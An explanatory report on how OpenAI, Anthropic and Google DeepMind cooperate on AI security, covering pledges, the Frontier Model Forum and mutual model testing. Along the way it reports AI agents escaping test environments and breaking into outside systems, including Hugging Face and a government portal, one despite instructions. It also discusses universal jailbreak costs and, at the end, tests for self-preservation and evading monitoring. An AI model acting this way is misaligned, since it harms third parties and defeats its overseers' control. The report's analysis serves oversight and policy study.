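# How OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind cooperate on AI security, and the limits of that cooperation

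## Why rival AI companies cooperate on security

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind develop frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They compete for customers, researchers and computer chips, but since 2023 they have also cooperated on security. They exchange information about attackers, have tested each other's models and, in 2026, began to act together against firms that copy those models. Each company chooses which efforts to join and can leave without legal penalty, so it is an open question how far this cooperation can replace checks by a regulator or another outside body.

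OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022 and remains best known for it. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Its Claude models sell largely to businesses, and the company took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory of Alphabet's subsidiary Google, builds the Gemini models. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI in June 2026, though Google was planning to raise $80 billion for its own AI expansion. The rivals also do business with each other, as Anthropic depends on Google, among others, for computing capacity.

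### What each company stands to lose

An AI company's most valuable asset is its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the filters and monitoring that the developer keeps on its own servers.

American securities law requires companies to disclose their risks before selling shares to the public, so Anthropic described its exposure in some detail in its 2026 prospectus. It named foreign states, state-sponsored hackers and its own staff as possible thieves, and warned that people might take jobs there under false identities (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). It also told investors that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident. Anthropic put off training its next model for more than a month to protect the weights better, and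 acknowledged that such pauses can delay revenue and leave it behind competitors (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures*, 2026).

OpenAI has already delayed its frontier training runs because of a security failure, as it reported in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In July 2026, models that it was testing escaped their test environment, entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data, and compromised part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Google also runs a search engine, an email service and a cloud business, so a breach there could affect people who never use Gemini, and possibly Anthropic as well.

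### The main threats

Theft of weights is the threat that most resembles ordinary industrial espionage. The others exploit the model while it stays where it is.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research non-profit FAR.AI broke known jailbreaks into their building blocks, recombined them automatically and ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models. It then estimated what an attacker would have to spend to find a "universal" jailbreak, one that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology or cyberattack. Finding universal jailbreaks in every field cost $58 for SpaceX's Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one,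 if one exists, would cost more than $14,000. The test covered a limited set of attacks, so this result is only partly reassuring. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute says the institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, although its experts needed more and more time to find them in certain models.

Attackers can also use a model in their own operations. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group that it identified as Chinese and state-sponsored using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to try to infiltrate about 30 targets. Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that a few of the intrusions succeeded (NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* lists the case among the main risks).

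Anyone with a customer account, or several thousand of them, can copy a model without breaking in. They do this through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Distillation is adversarial when the owner of the copied model forbids it. By April 2026 the three companies were sharing information to detect adversarial distillation, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026).

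The newest threat comes from the companies' own agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Some agents have entered systems that nobody meant them to. Besides the Hugging Face case, Anthropic and Meta found break-ins by their own models in mid-2026, and in September the Australian prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health-statistics portal, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) recounts. In these cases the developer had to report on itself, because there was no outside attacker to warn the others about.

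### Security and safety

Security means protecting models, their weights and outside computer systems from theft, attack and misuse. Safety also covers harm that a model causes without an attacker, for example when it carries out a task in a way its developer never intended. Safety therefore includes work on alignment, which aims to make a model behave as its developer intends.

Companies and journalists seldom distinguish security from safety. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) described the delay as a security measure. The next day, SecurityWeek's headline, *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026), attributed it to safety. Both descriptions had a basis, because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said the delay was meant to guard the model's weights better and to improve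 alignment (quoted in Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). The description of the Hugging Face break-in changed in a similar way. OpenAI (2026) first announced it under the heading "Security", but five weeks later the company explained it largely as a case of misaligned models.

Agents account for much of this overlap. If a model breaks into another company's servers, the break-in is a security problem for the victim and a safety problem for the developer. After the incident, OpenAI promised more isolated test environments and tighter control over access to weights. Both measures hinder thieves as well as misbehaving models.

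Loose wording matters when companies make promises. In September 2026, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said the company was working with Anthropic and Google on "safety", as reported in Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). This could mean shared limits on dangerous models, or only an exchange of data about hackers.

### Voluntary cooperation and external oversight

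In voluntary cooperation, companies set the scope of their joint work and can leave without legal penalty. In external oversight, a body that the companies do not control checks them and has a right to information or the power to impose consequences. An independent reviewer does not necessarily have either. Anthropic explained in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that, after discovering its models had entered real systems, it had opened talks with METR, an independent evaluator, about a review with access to all the transcripts. METR could draw its own conclusions, but it would see the transcripts because Anthropic chose to show them.

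By July 2026 the heads of all three companies had called for some form of outside authority, modeled on bodies as different as the American aviation regulator and the international nuclear inspectorate, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

Most of the existing cooperation runs through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In 2025 its members agreed to share threat information, meaning technical facts about attackers, their methods and the flaws they use. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes this sharing from incident reporting. Sharing is continuous, runs in several directions and depends on trust, whereas in incident reporting a company notifies an authority after an event that meets set criteria, usually because the law requires it.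 The Forum cautions that companies will share less if they expect doing so to lead to penalties, lawsuits or an advantage for rivals. It has an interest in saying this, since its members are the companies that would have to report, but it is probably right.

### The incentive problem in numbers

All the figures in this example are invented, and only their relative size matters.

Suppose that company A notices a hacking group at work and can warn company B. Sending the warning loses A 1 point, in staff time and in knowledge handed to a rival, and gains B 5 points. If the two never dealt with each other again, A would have no selfish reason to send it. But attackers keep coming, so the companies face this choice repeatedly. If each warns the other whenever it can, each gains 5 points and loses 1 per round, for a net gain of 4. A company that stays silent saves 1 point once, but if its rival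 then stops sending warnings, it misses out on 4 points in every later round. With these numbers, silence is the better selfish choice only when the chance of another round is below one in five. The calculation assumes that B can tell when A is holding back, which is hard because B has no record of a warning that A never sent.

Now suppose that A discovers a failure of its own, such as one of its agents breaking into a stranger's server. If A admits it, A loses 20 through lost customers, lawsuits and attention from regulators. B gains 5 because it can look for the same mistake, and the public gains 50. The admission produces a net benefit of 35, but A is worse off. Repetition no longer helps, because even if B admits its own failures in return, A gains only 5 for every 20 it loses. The public gains the most, but it is not part of the exchange and has nothing to offer A in return.

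| What the company passes on | Cost to sender | Gain to rival | Gain to public | Net gain overall | Result per round for each company if both always share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News of an outside attacker | 1 | 5 | not counted | +4 | +4 |
| News of its own failure | 20 | 5 | 50 | +35 | −15 |

The prediction is that cooperation between AI companies should be strong against common outside enemies and weak on the companies' own failings.

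The example also treats the two companies as equals, which they may not be. A company with strong defences will often share more useful information than it receives. On these figures, it breaks even if it sends five warnings for each one it receives. Beyond that, it helps a competitor at a net loss to itself. It may still have reason to share because, as FAR.AI points out, an attacker whom one model refuses will probably try another, so what attackers can do depends largely on the least well-defended model they can reach.

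### What could change the sums

A better reputation can offset some of the harm a company suffers by admitting a problem. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had drawn them to Anthropic. He writes that those companies then almost always took more interest in that practice. This is one chief executive's account of his own firm's influence, and he acknowledges in the same essay that commercial competition also discourages responsible practices.

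Liability can discourage or encourage disclosure. A company that admits a failure gives evidence to the people it harmed, which adds to the loss of 20 from disclosure in the example. But a law that punishes concealment gives companies a reason to disclose. For that law to work in the example, the expected penalty must exceed 20, so if the authorities uncover only one in four hidden failures, the penalty itself must be above 80.

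Each company has a stake in its rivals' conduct because it fears regulation. Anthropic warned investors that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation, even if its own models were not at fault (quoted in Boston 25 News, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*). That risk makes it more valuable to warn a competitor privately, but it also makes public admissions more damaging, so it could lead companies to be more open with each other than with the public.

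The events of July 2026 fit the prediction only in part. OpenAI acknowledged its role in the Hugging Face intrusion after Hugging Face had made it public. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs, found three break-ins and published them within ten days of OpenAI's announcement. The two affected organisations it had reached had not noticed the break-ins, so Anthropic could have kept quiet, and by the logic of the example it should have. But Anthropic began looking only because of OpenAI's disclosure, and an admission is presumably less damaging when a rival has just made a worse one.

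### How other industries share threat information

Lehane defended the three-way talks by pointing to airlines, which have long helped each other on safety. Cybersecurity is a closer match for what the AI companies have built so far. American banks, power companies, hospitals and firms in other sectors share information about threats through Information Sharing and Analysis Centers. A 1998 presidential directive encouraged industry to set them up, but most are non-profits that their members fund and govern. A bank that spots a new piece of malicious software sends its technical traces to the centre for finance, which alerts the other members, often without naming the bank. Members mainly share news about outside attackers, which is the kind of information in the example that companies lose little by sharing. The Frontier Model Forum works in much the same way.

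Aviation has found a way to collect information that people have reason to withhold. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics report near-misses and their own mistakes to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA, the American space agency, has run since 1976. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates the industry, funds the system. NASA removes names before it passes anything on, and the regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, though not for accidents or crimes. People therefore risk less by admitting a mistake, and their reports go to an agency that neither competes with the airlines nor punishes them. This voluntary system operates alongside mandatory rules. Airlines must notify the National Transportation Safety Board of every accident, and the regulator can ground their aircraft.

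## 2023 and 2024: voluntary pledges and how they were kept

The AI companies began without mandatory rules like those in aviation. Between July 2023 and May 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google made two sets of promises to governments, one in Washington and one in Seoul, with no penalty for breaking either. They also helped found an organisation to carry out part of the Washington promises.

### The White House commitments

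On 21 July 2023 the White House secured eight voluntary commitments from seven companies, including all three. President Biden said they had a "fundamental obligation" to make sure their products were safe, as the law firm WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023) records. Eight more companies signed that September and Apple followed in July 2024, according to Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

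Half of the commitments bear directly on security. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), which contains the full text, is most specific about model weights. Companies promised to limit access to unreleased weights to staff whose jobs require it, to keep the weights in a secure environment and to run a programme for detecting insider threats, or employees who might steal or leak them. They also promised red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers, using both their own staff and independent experts. They agreed to reward outsiders who reported flaws. The companies would "work toward" sharing information with each other and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to bypass safeguards, and would establish or join a forum for doing so. A separate commitment, to publish a report on every significant new model, became important later.

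The July version of the commitments applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, so it did not cover a new model that merely equalled OpenAI's GPT-4. The September version covered any model more powerful than the signatory's own best. Neither version made anyone responsible for checking that the companies complied. The White House called the commitments only a first step towards binding obligations, and the companies intended them to last until regulation on the same subjects came into force. President Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, which was part of what was meant to follow the commitments, but he did not undo the commitments themselves.

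### The Frontier Model Forum

Later in July 2023, the three companies and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, fulfilling the pledge they had just made to establish or join such a forum. In their joint announcement, published by Google as *Frontier Model Forum*, the companies set three tasks for the first year: identifying good safety practices, coordinating research (starting with a public library of tests for frontier models), and setting up secure channels for companies and governments to exchange information about risks.

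The founders kept control of the new body. They said they would write its charter, arrange its funding and lead its work through a working group and an executive board. An advisory board would help guide strategy, and the founders planned to consult governments and civil society on the design. Membership was open to organisations that develop and deploy frontier models, show a strong commitment to safety and contribute to joint work. The announcement included no penalty for members that failed to meet these criteria.

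In October 2023 the Forum appointed its first executive director, Chris Meserole, who had run an AI initiative at the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute. DailyAI's *Big Tech AI companies launch $10 million AI Safety Fund* (2023) reports that the founders also announced a $10 million fund for safety research. The money was for independent researchers, and some of it came from philanthropic donors. Amazon and Meta joined the Forum in May 2024.

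Information sharing took longer. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes a trusted sharing mechanism as part of the Forum's mandate from the start, but the members did not sign their agreement on it until March 2025, 20 months after the founding.

### The Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024, at a summit hosted by the British and South Korean governments, 16 companies accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included all three labs, Elon Musk's xAI, the Chinese developer Zhipu and G42 of the United Arab Emirates. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text.

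Its central idea is a threshold at which a severe risk from a model would become intolerable. Each company was to define this threshold in a safety framework published before the next summit, in France in early 2025. It would then test how close its models were to the threshold and describe the safeguards, including protection of unreleased weights, that would keep them below it. If no safeguard could do so, the company would not develop or deploy the model.

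That last promise went well beyond the White House text, but the companies set their own thresholds and judged for themselves whether a model had crossed one. They could withhold information from the public if publishing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit, but they were still supposed to share the details with trusted parties such as their home governments. Their approaches could also "evolve", provided they explained the changes publicly.

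Publishing a framework was the easiest part of the Seoul pledge to verify. By March 2025, after the deadline, 20 companies had signed the pledge and 12 had published a framework, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic had released its framework in September 2023, eight months before Seoul, and says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones within a few months. The pledge therefore largely confirmed what the three companies were already doing.

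### What supporters and sceptics expected

Supporters expected voluntary pledges to work faster than legislation and to prepare for it. Anna Makanju, then OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, said when the Forum was founded that advanced AI required oversight and governance, and that the Forum was well placed to act quickly. Anthropic hoped for a "race to the top", in which one company's published safeguards would push competitors to adopt similar ones and lawmakers would eventually require them. This has partly happened. Anthropic (2026) points to laws in California and New York and to the European Union's code of practice, which now require companies to publish such frameworks.

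The sceptics had a simpler doubt, which ITPro raised after Seoul when it asked, in the headline of *Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, and Google just promised to halt AI development*, whether the companies would stick to their promise. Wang and colleagues later explained how a pledge without a penalty can fail. A company may carry out only part of it, or act in ways nobody can verify, and the public may believe something has changed when nothing has.

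The first attempt to check whether the companies had kept their pledges relied on asking them. A year after the White House announcement, Melissa Heikkilä, writing for MIT Technology Review, contacted the seven original signatories, and six replied. She found progress on red-teaming and on marking AI-generated content, but less evidence of information sharing or public reporting.

### Scoring the White House pledges

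Wang and colleagues tried to measure compliance more systematically. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the original text, and applied them to all 16 signatories. A company earned a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had met the indicator. Two researchers scored every case separately and agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. The results therefore depend a fair amount on judgement, which the researchers attribute largely to the pledges' vague wording.

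The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, Anthropic second with 80% and Google third with 77%, while Apple was last with 13%. The commitments closest to security, with the one on public reports, produced these results:

| Share of indicators met (%) | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Average of 16 companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 100 | 100 | 67 | 35 |
| Information sharing | 100 | 100 | 75 | 53 |
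| Security of model weights | 67 | 67 | 33 | 17 or 23 |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 100 | 100 | 50 | 34 |
| Public reports on models | 71 | 100 | 86 | 64 |
| All eight commitments | 83 | 80 | 77 | 53 |

Weight security was the weakest of the eight commitments on both of the averages the study gives for it. The averages differ because the study scores the data company Palantir at zero in the text and 100% in the table. The study assessed weight security on only three indicators. OpenAI had not documented a programme against insider threats. Anthropic had documented one, but had not shown that it restricted access to weights to the staff who needed it. Google had shown only that it restricted access in this way.

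This doesn't prove that Google guarded its weights less carefully than the others. The study measures disclosure, and apart from the commitment on public reports, the companies had never promised to publish what they did. A company with excellent defences might keep quiet about them to avoid helping thieves. Wang and colleagues accept this, but point out that each of the three indicators was met by at least one company, so some disclosure must be compatible with security. That is a fair argument for stating that an insider programme exists, but a weaker one for publishing details that would let an outsider judge whether the programme works. A confidential inspection would be a better way to judge that than any publication.

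The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, which averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. They were also among the largest AI developers and had the most staff to write policies and reports, which probably explains their scores better than Forum membership does. Membership counted almost directly toward one indicator, but a single indicator changes a score by only 3.3 percentage points.

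With no penalty for breaking their pledges, companies most reliably did what they already had commercial reasons to do. All 16 published their models' capabilities, which also helps to market them. OpenAI, which had the highest overall score, missed the indicator for reporting its models' limitations. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with a government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models for testing.

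### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. It advertised the model as ahead of its rivals by "meaningful margins". Fortune (2025) reported in April that critics saw the missing report as a breach of both the White House and the Seoul commitments.

Google's head of product for Gemini, Tulsee Doshi, said the release was "experimental". She said the company had already run safety tests and would publish them when the model went into full production. But by then Google had opened the model to all of its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions, according to TIME. Google published a short model card, a developer's description of a model and its tests, 22 days after the release. It published details of specific tests on 28 April. The tests showed that the model had improved significantly in areas including hacking, though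 not yet to a level that Google considered dangerous.

In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI UK, to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. They called the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). They also objected that Google had not said whether the UK's AI Security Institute had tested the model. They asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable and to name its outside testers.

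Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul, and that the institute and other outside testers had examined the model. Google told TIME that the institute had received the model only after the release, and named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis as other testers.

The wording of the pledges gave Google a defence. The White House text required a report but set no date for it, and the Seoul text called for companies to explain how governments were involved in assessing risks "if at all". The lawmakers still had the better argument, because a safety report is meant to let others judge a model before they rely on it, and a product open to hundreds of millions of people is not an experiment in any ordinary sense. But nobody had the authority to decide between the two readings, so Google could declare itself compliant.

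Publicity had some effect. Google had earlier left a press question about government testing unanswered, but it named its testers when the lawmakers' complaint was about to appear. That was five months after the release, too late to affect it. Other companies also published safety reports late or not at all. OpenAI took 22 days to publish one for Deep Research, its research tool, and published none for GPT-4.1, which it said was not a frontier model. xAI had released no report for Grok 4 when TIME's article appeared.

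### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

The Gemini dispute concerned a late document, but Anthropic had made a much more demanding promise. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 required stronger safeguards for more capable models, and a pause if those safeguards were not ready. Anthropic described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it could keep the risks at an acceptable level.

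As the author of this policy, Anthropic could change it, and in May 2025 it narrowed the security standard known as AI Safety Level 3. Until then, the only insiders the standard did not require Anthropic to guard against were the most sophisticated ones working for a state. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider whom a state had compromised. Anthropic argued in the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that the main danger at that level was that many people might get help with weapons, and that a universal jailbreak was a likelier route to that than theft by a few employees. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic made the change in the same month that it first applied the standard to a model.

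The larger change came on 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 of the policy removed the commitment to pause. Anthropic's main argument was that the risk to society depends on what all developers do. If it stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. NDTV's *Anthropic Drops Its Core Safety Pledge Amid Deadline Threat From US Government* quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". NDTV also noted that the US defence secretary had just given Anthropic a deadline to open its technology to unrestricted military use. Anthropic did not give the deadline as a reason for the change.

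Anthropic did give two other reasons. The first was that tests could not clearly establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high. The second was that a single company could not put some of the strongest safeguards in place alone. Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which had judged that protecting model weights against the most capable state attackers was not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

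The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what other companies do from what it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic keeps its existing protections, but security strong enough to stop most state-backed thieves, which RAND calls Security Level 4, is now one of the recommendations. Anthropic replaced the old promise with a published roadmap of non-binding goals and a risk report every three to six months, with outside review in certain cases.

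Anthropic still commits to delaying models that could automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams, but only in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the catastrophic risks, and Anthropic has not yet done the same. It has promised no delay in the most likely situation, where several companies are close together and at least one is careless or secretive. Anthropic also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in, so its remaining promise depends partly on how much its rivals reveal.

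*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research centre GovAI, sets out four arguments against the change. First, a real pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have moved governments to act, whereas a report that admits high risk while justifying deployment will not. Second, other companies may use Anthropic's decision as an excuse to weaken their own policies. Third, most of the new transparency depends on Anthropic assessing itself. Fourth, if the problem is that no company can act alone, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation.

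The old promise was also less firm than it looked. Since October 2024 a footnote had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund write that many people had taken the commitment as binding and that Anthropic did not correct them. The two had always doubted that the company would pause, and they came to mildly favour the new version because they preferred an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic would not keep. They add that the old policy gave Anthropic a motive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so would have triggered the policy's burdens.

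Anthropic's honesty about its weaker promise does not make up for the loss of the stronger one. If competition makes it too damaging for Anthropic to pause alone, the same is presumably true of OpenAI and Google, and a pledge by any of them to do so deserves little confidence. Anthropic draws a similar conclusion in the policy, writing that it would probably be best for third parties to judge the safety arguments of all relevant frontier developers.

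The non-binding goals have had some effect. Anthropic aimed to build, by January 2027, an internal system at least as good at finding jailbreaks as all the participants in its public reward scheme combined. In October 2026 it reported in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it had succeeded. But Anthropic had chosen a goal it thought achievable, and it judged the result itself.

Nine months after dropping the commitment, Anthropic slowed down anyway. Besides delaying training of its next model, it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Its shares rose on the news, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. That is some evidence that a company can slow down alone without suffering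 for it, though a day's trading is a poor measure of the customers it may lose over several months.

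## 2025: sharing threat information and testing each other's models

The pledges of 2023 and 2024 required little contact between the companies, because each wrote its own policy and guarded its own weights. In 2025 the companies began technical work that required them to cooperate. In March the members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to exchange information about threats, and that summer OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models.

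### What the March 2025 agreement covers

The Frontier Model Forum announced the agreement on 28 March 2025, after all its members had signed it. The Forum's staff had spent about a year working with the members' experts and lawyers to determine what the companies could share and what legal protection they needed. The full text is not public, so outsiders depend on the Forum's descriptions. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories of information.

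Vulnerabilities are flaws that weaken a model or its safeguards, such as a new jailbreak. Threats are attempts to access or manipulate a model without permission. A member might, for example, share the internet addresses that a hacking group uses. Capabilities of concern are abilities of a frontier model that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone develop a biological weapon.

The Forum has deliberately kept the agreement narrow. It covers grave risks to national security and public safety, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and advanced cyberattacks. It presumably excludes minor jailbreaks, such as getting a chatbot to swear. The Forum argues that a narrow scope brings together the teams that build the defences and gives them information they can use.

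A company reveals more when it shares a capability of concern than when it warns of a hacker, because it tells rivals what its own model can do, perhaps before the model is on sale, and admits to having built something dangerous. The agreement addresses part of this problem by restricting how recipients may use the information. The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief lists nine permitted uses, all for safety or security. A company may use a rival's information to detect attackers, design tests, repair its own weaknesses or generate artificial training examples that close a known gap. The list does not include making a product more competitive. The Forum has not explained how it would detect a breach or what would happen to a member that committed one.

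### How a jailbreak reaches a rival

Suppose a tester at Anthropic finds a jailbreak that gets Claude to explain how to make a chemical weapon. Anthropic may share the jailbreak because it is a vulnerability and its subject is within the agreement's scope. Anthropic does not have to share it, because the agreement is voluntary.

If Anthropic decides to share the jailbreak, it can send it through the confidential channel that the Forum designed to protect intellectual property and comply with competition law. Researchers at OpenAI can then try the jailbreak on their own models. If it works on those too, they are allowed to add it to their tests, train the next model to refuse it and adjust the systems that detect misuse.

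The Forum has explained how this route starts and ends better than what happens in between. It has not said whether its own staff see the jailbreak, whether all members receive it at once or how quickly it reaches them. It also has not published any deadline for fixing flaws or any requirement to tell the sender whether the jailbreak worked. OpenAI could learn of a serious flaw through this route and not fix it, and Anthropic might never find out.

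The closest real examples of such sharing came before the agreement. Anthropic had published several jailbreaks and OpenAI had published reports on threats it had detected, and the Forum helped notify researchers at other members. So the contacts worked, at least for information the companies were willing to publish. Sharing a flaw that a company would rather keep quiet would be a harder test, and the Forum has given no example of a company doing so.

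### What the members have exchanged

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, published in February 2026, reported that in the agreement's first year members had shared the kinds of information it covers, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They had also used the agreement to prepare guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts, which are questions that a scientist or security engineer might ask for good reasons and an attacker for bad ones. Three months later, the Forum added that the shared information had led to concrete improvements at member companies.

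The Forum has not named any of those improvements, or said how much information the members exchanged or which of them supplied it. One of the six companies might provide nearly all of it. The Forum's examples include flaws and remedies, but no case in which a member told the others about a dangerous capability of its own model. Members have the least incentive to share that kind of news, because it would harm them most. The lack of an example is only weak evidence that they withhold it, though, because the Forum would have good reason not to publicize one.

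Chris Meserole told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives that channels of this kind should favour useful signals over volume (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). He is right that a simple count would mislead, because a member could look generous by sending a thousand trivial jailbreaks. But the Forum could, without helping attackers, publish what share of the items were new to the companies that received them and how long those companies took to act. Without figures like these, outsiders can't tell whether the exchange is busy or nearly idle.

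### Sharing, reporting and responding

Besides information sharing and incident reporting, the Forum's May 2026 brief describes a third activity, incident response, which means containing an incident, limiting the damage and recovering from it. The jailbreak in the example could lead to all three. Anthropic would share information by warning OpenAI about the jailbreak. If a criminal then used it to cause serious harm, Anthropic would report the incident to an authority if the law required it, and its engineers would respond by blocking the criminal's accounts and repairing the safeguard.

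The Frontier Model Forum wants to keep these activities apart for practical reasons. Too broad a reporting duty could overwhelm an authority with minor cases, and too short a deadline could force companies to report before they understand what went wrong. The authority also needs staff who can act on the reports. Above all, the Forum warns against rules that would require a company to report information because it had shared it in confidence.

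In its slides at a workshop of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US government's standards agency, the Frontier Model Forum said that it "is not involved in mandatory incident reporting".

Near misses, such as an agent almost escaping from its test environment, are the difficult cases. The Forum thinks voluntary channels generally suit them better than mandatory reports. But a regulator could learn a great deal from near misses, and the Forum's own channel is open only to its members. A system like the one NASA runs for American pilots could address the Forum's concern if the law protected companies that reported near misses in good faith. The reports would still go to someone other than a competitor.

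Meserole's testimony unintentionally supports doing this. He said that the newest models' hacking abilities followed a trend visible for nearly two years, yet policymakers had known little about it. By then the companies had had a channel for discussing such capabilities for more than a year. Many developers also brief the US government individually, as he pointed out, but evidently neither those briefings nor the Forum's public reports had been enough to inform policymakers.

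Meserole's proposals were modest. He asked for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust law and export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology abroad. He also asked agencies to explain when they might have to publish information that companies give them voluntarily. He promised not to advocate specific policy measures, but advised Congress to strengthen existing channels before creating new ones. That may well be faster, and it also suits the Forum, which runs one of those channels.

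### Developers outside the agreement

In June 2026 the Forum still had only six members: its four founders, Amazon and Meta. No Chinese developer was a member, and neither was SpaceX, whose Grok 4.5 was by far the cheapest model to jailbreak in FAR.AI's tests. So if Anthropic warns only OpenAI and Google about a threat, attackers can still turn to the models that are easiest to jailbreak.

The Forum said in February that it intended to try sharing information with non-members, starting with other frontier developers. A collection of working jailbreaks is valuable to attackers, and each new recipient gives them another place to steal it from. A company may also share less if it distrusts one of the recipients. These are good reasons to expand slowly, but the developers who most need help may then be the last to get it.

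### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal tests on each other's models. Both published their findings on 27 August. Google DeepMind took no part, so neither company's tests covered Gemini.

Anthropic examined OpenAI's general-purpose models GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, which were trained to work through a problem before answering. OpenAI examined Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. All six were already on the market, and the testers used them through each developer's API, the interface that lets paying customers connect their own software to a model. Each company relaxed some of the filters around its models that would have blocked the test questions. The results therefore show how the models themselves behaved, without some of the safeguards that ordinary users of ChatGPT or Claude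 would have encountered.

The access was not quite equal. OpenAI could read and quote Claude's written reasoning, whereas Anthropic had to leave out any test that depended on seeing the private reasoning of OpenAI's models. Anthropic also left out o3-pro, OpenAI's most powerful reasoning model, because Anthropic's tools did not work well with that model's interface.

Anthropic concentrated on what models might do in tempting or stressful situations. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes simulated conversations in which a version of Claude played the user and adapted its approach. The researchers collected about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 longer ones for each model, and a second Claude model scored the results. They looked for help with crimes, flattery of the user, attempts at self-preservation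 and the ability to evade monitoring.

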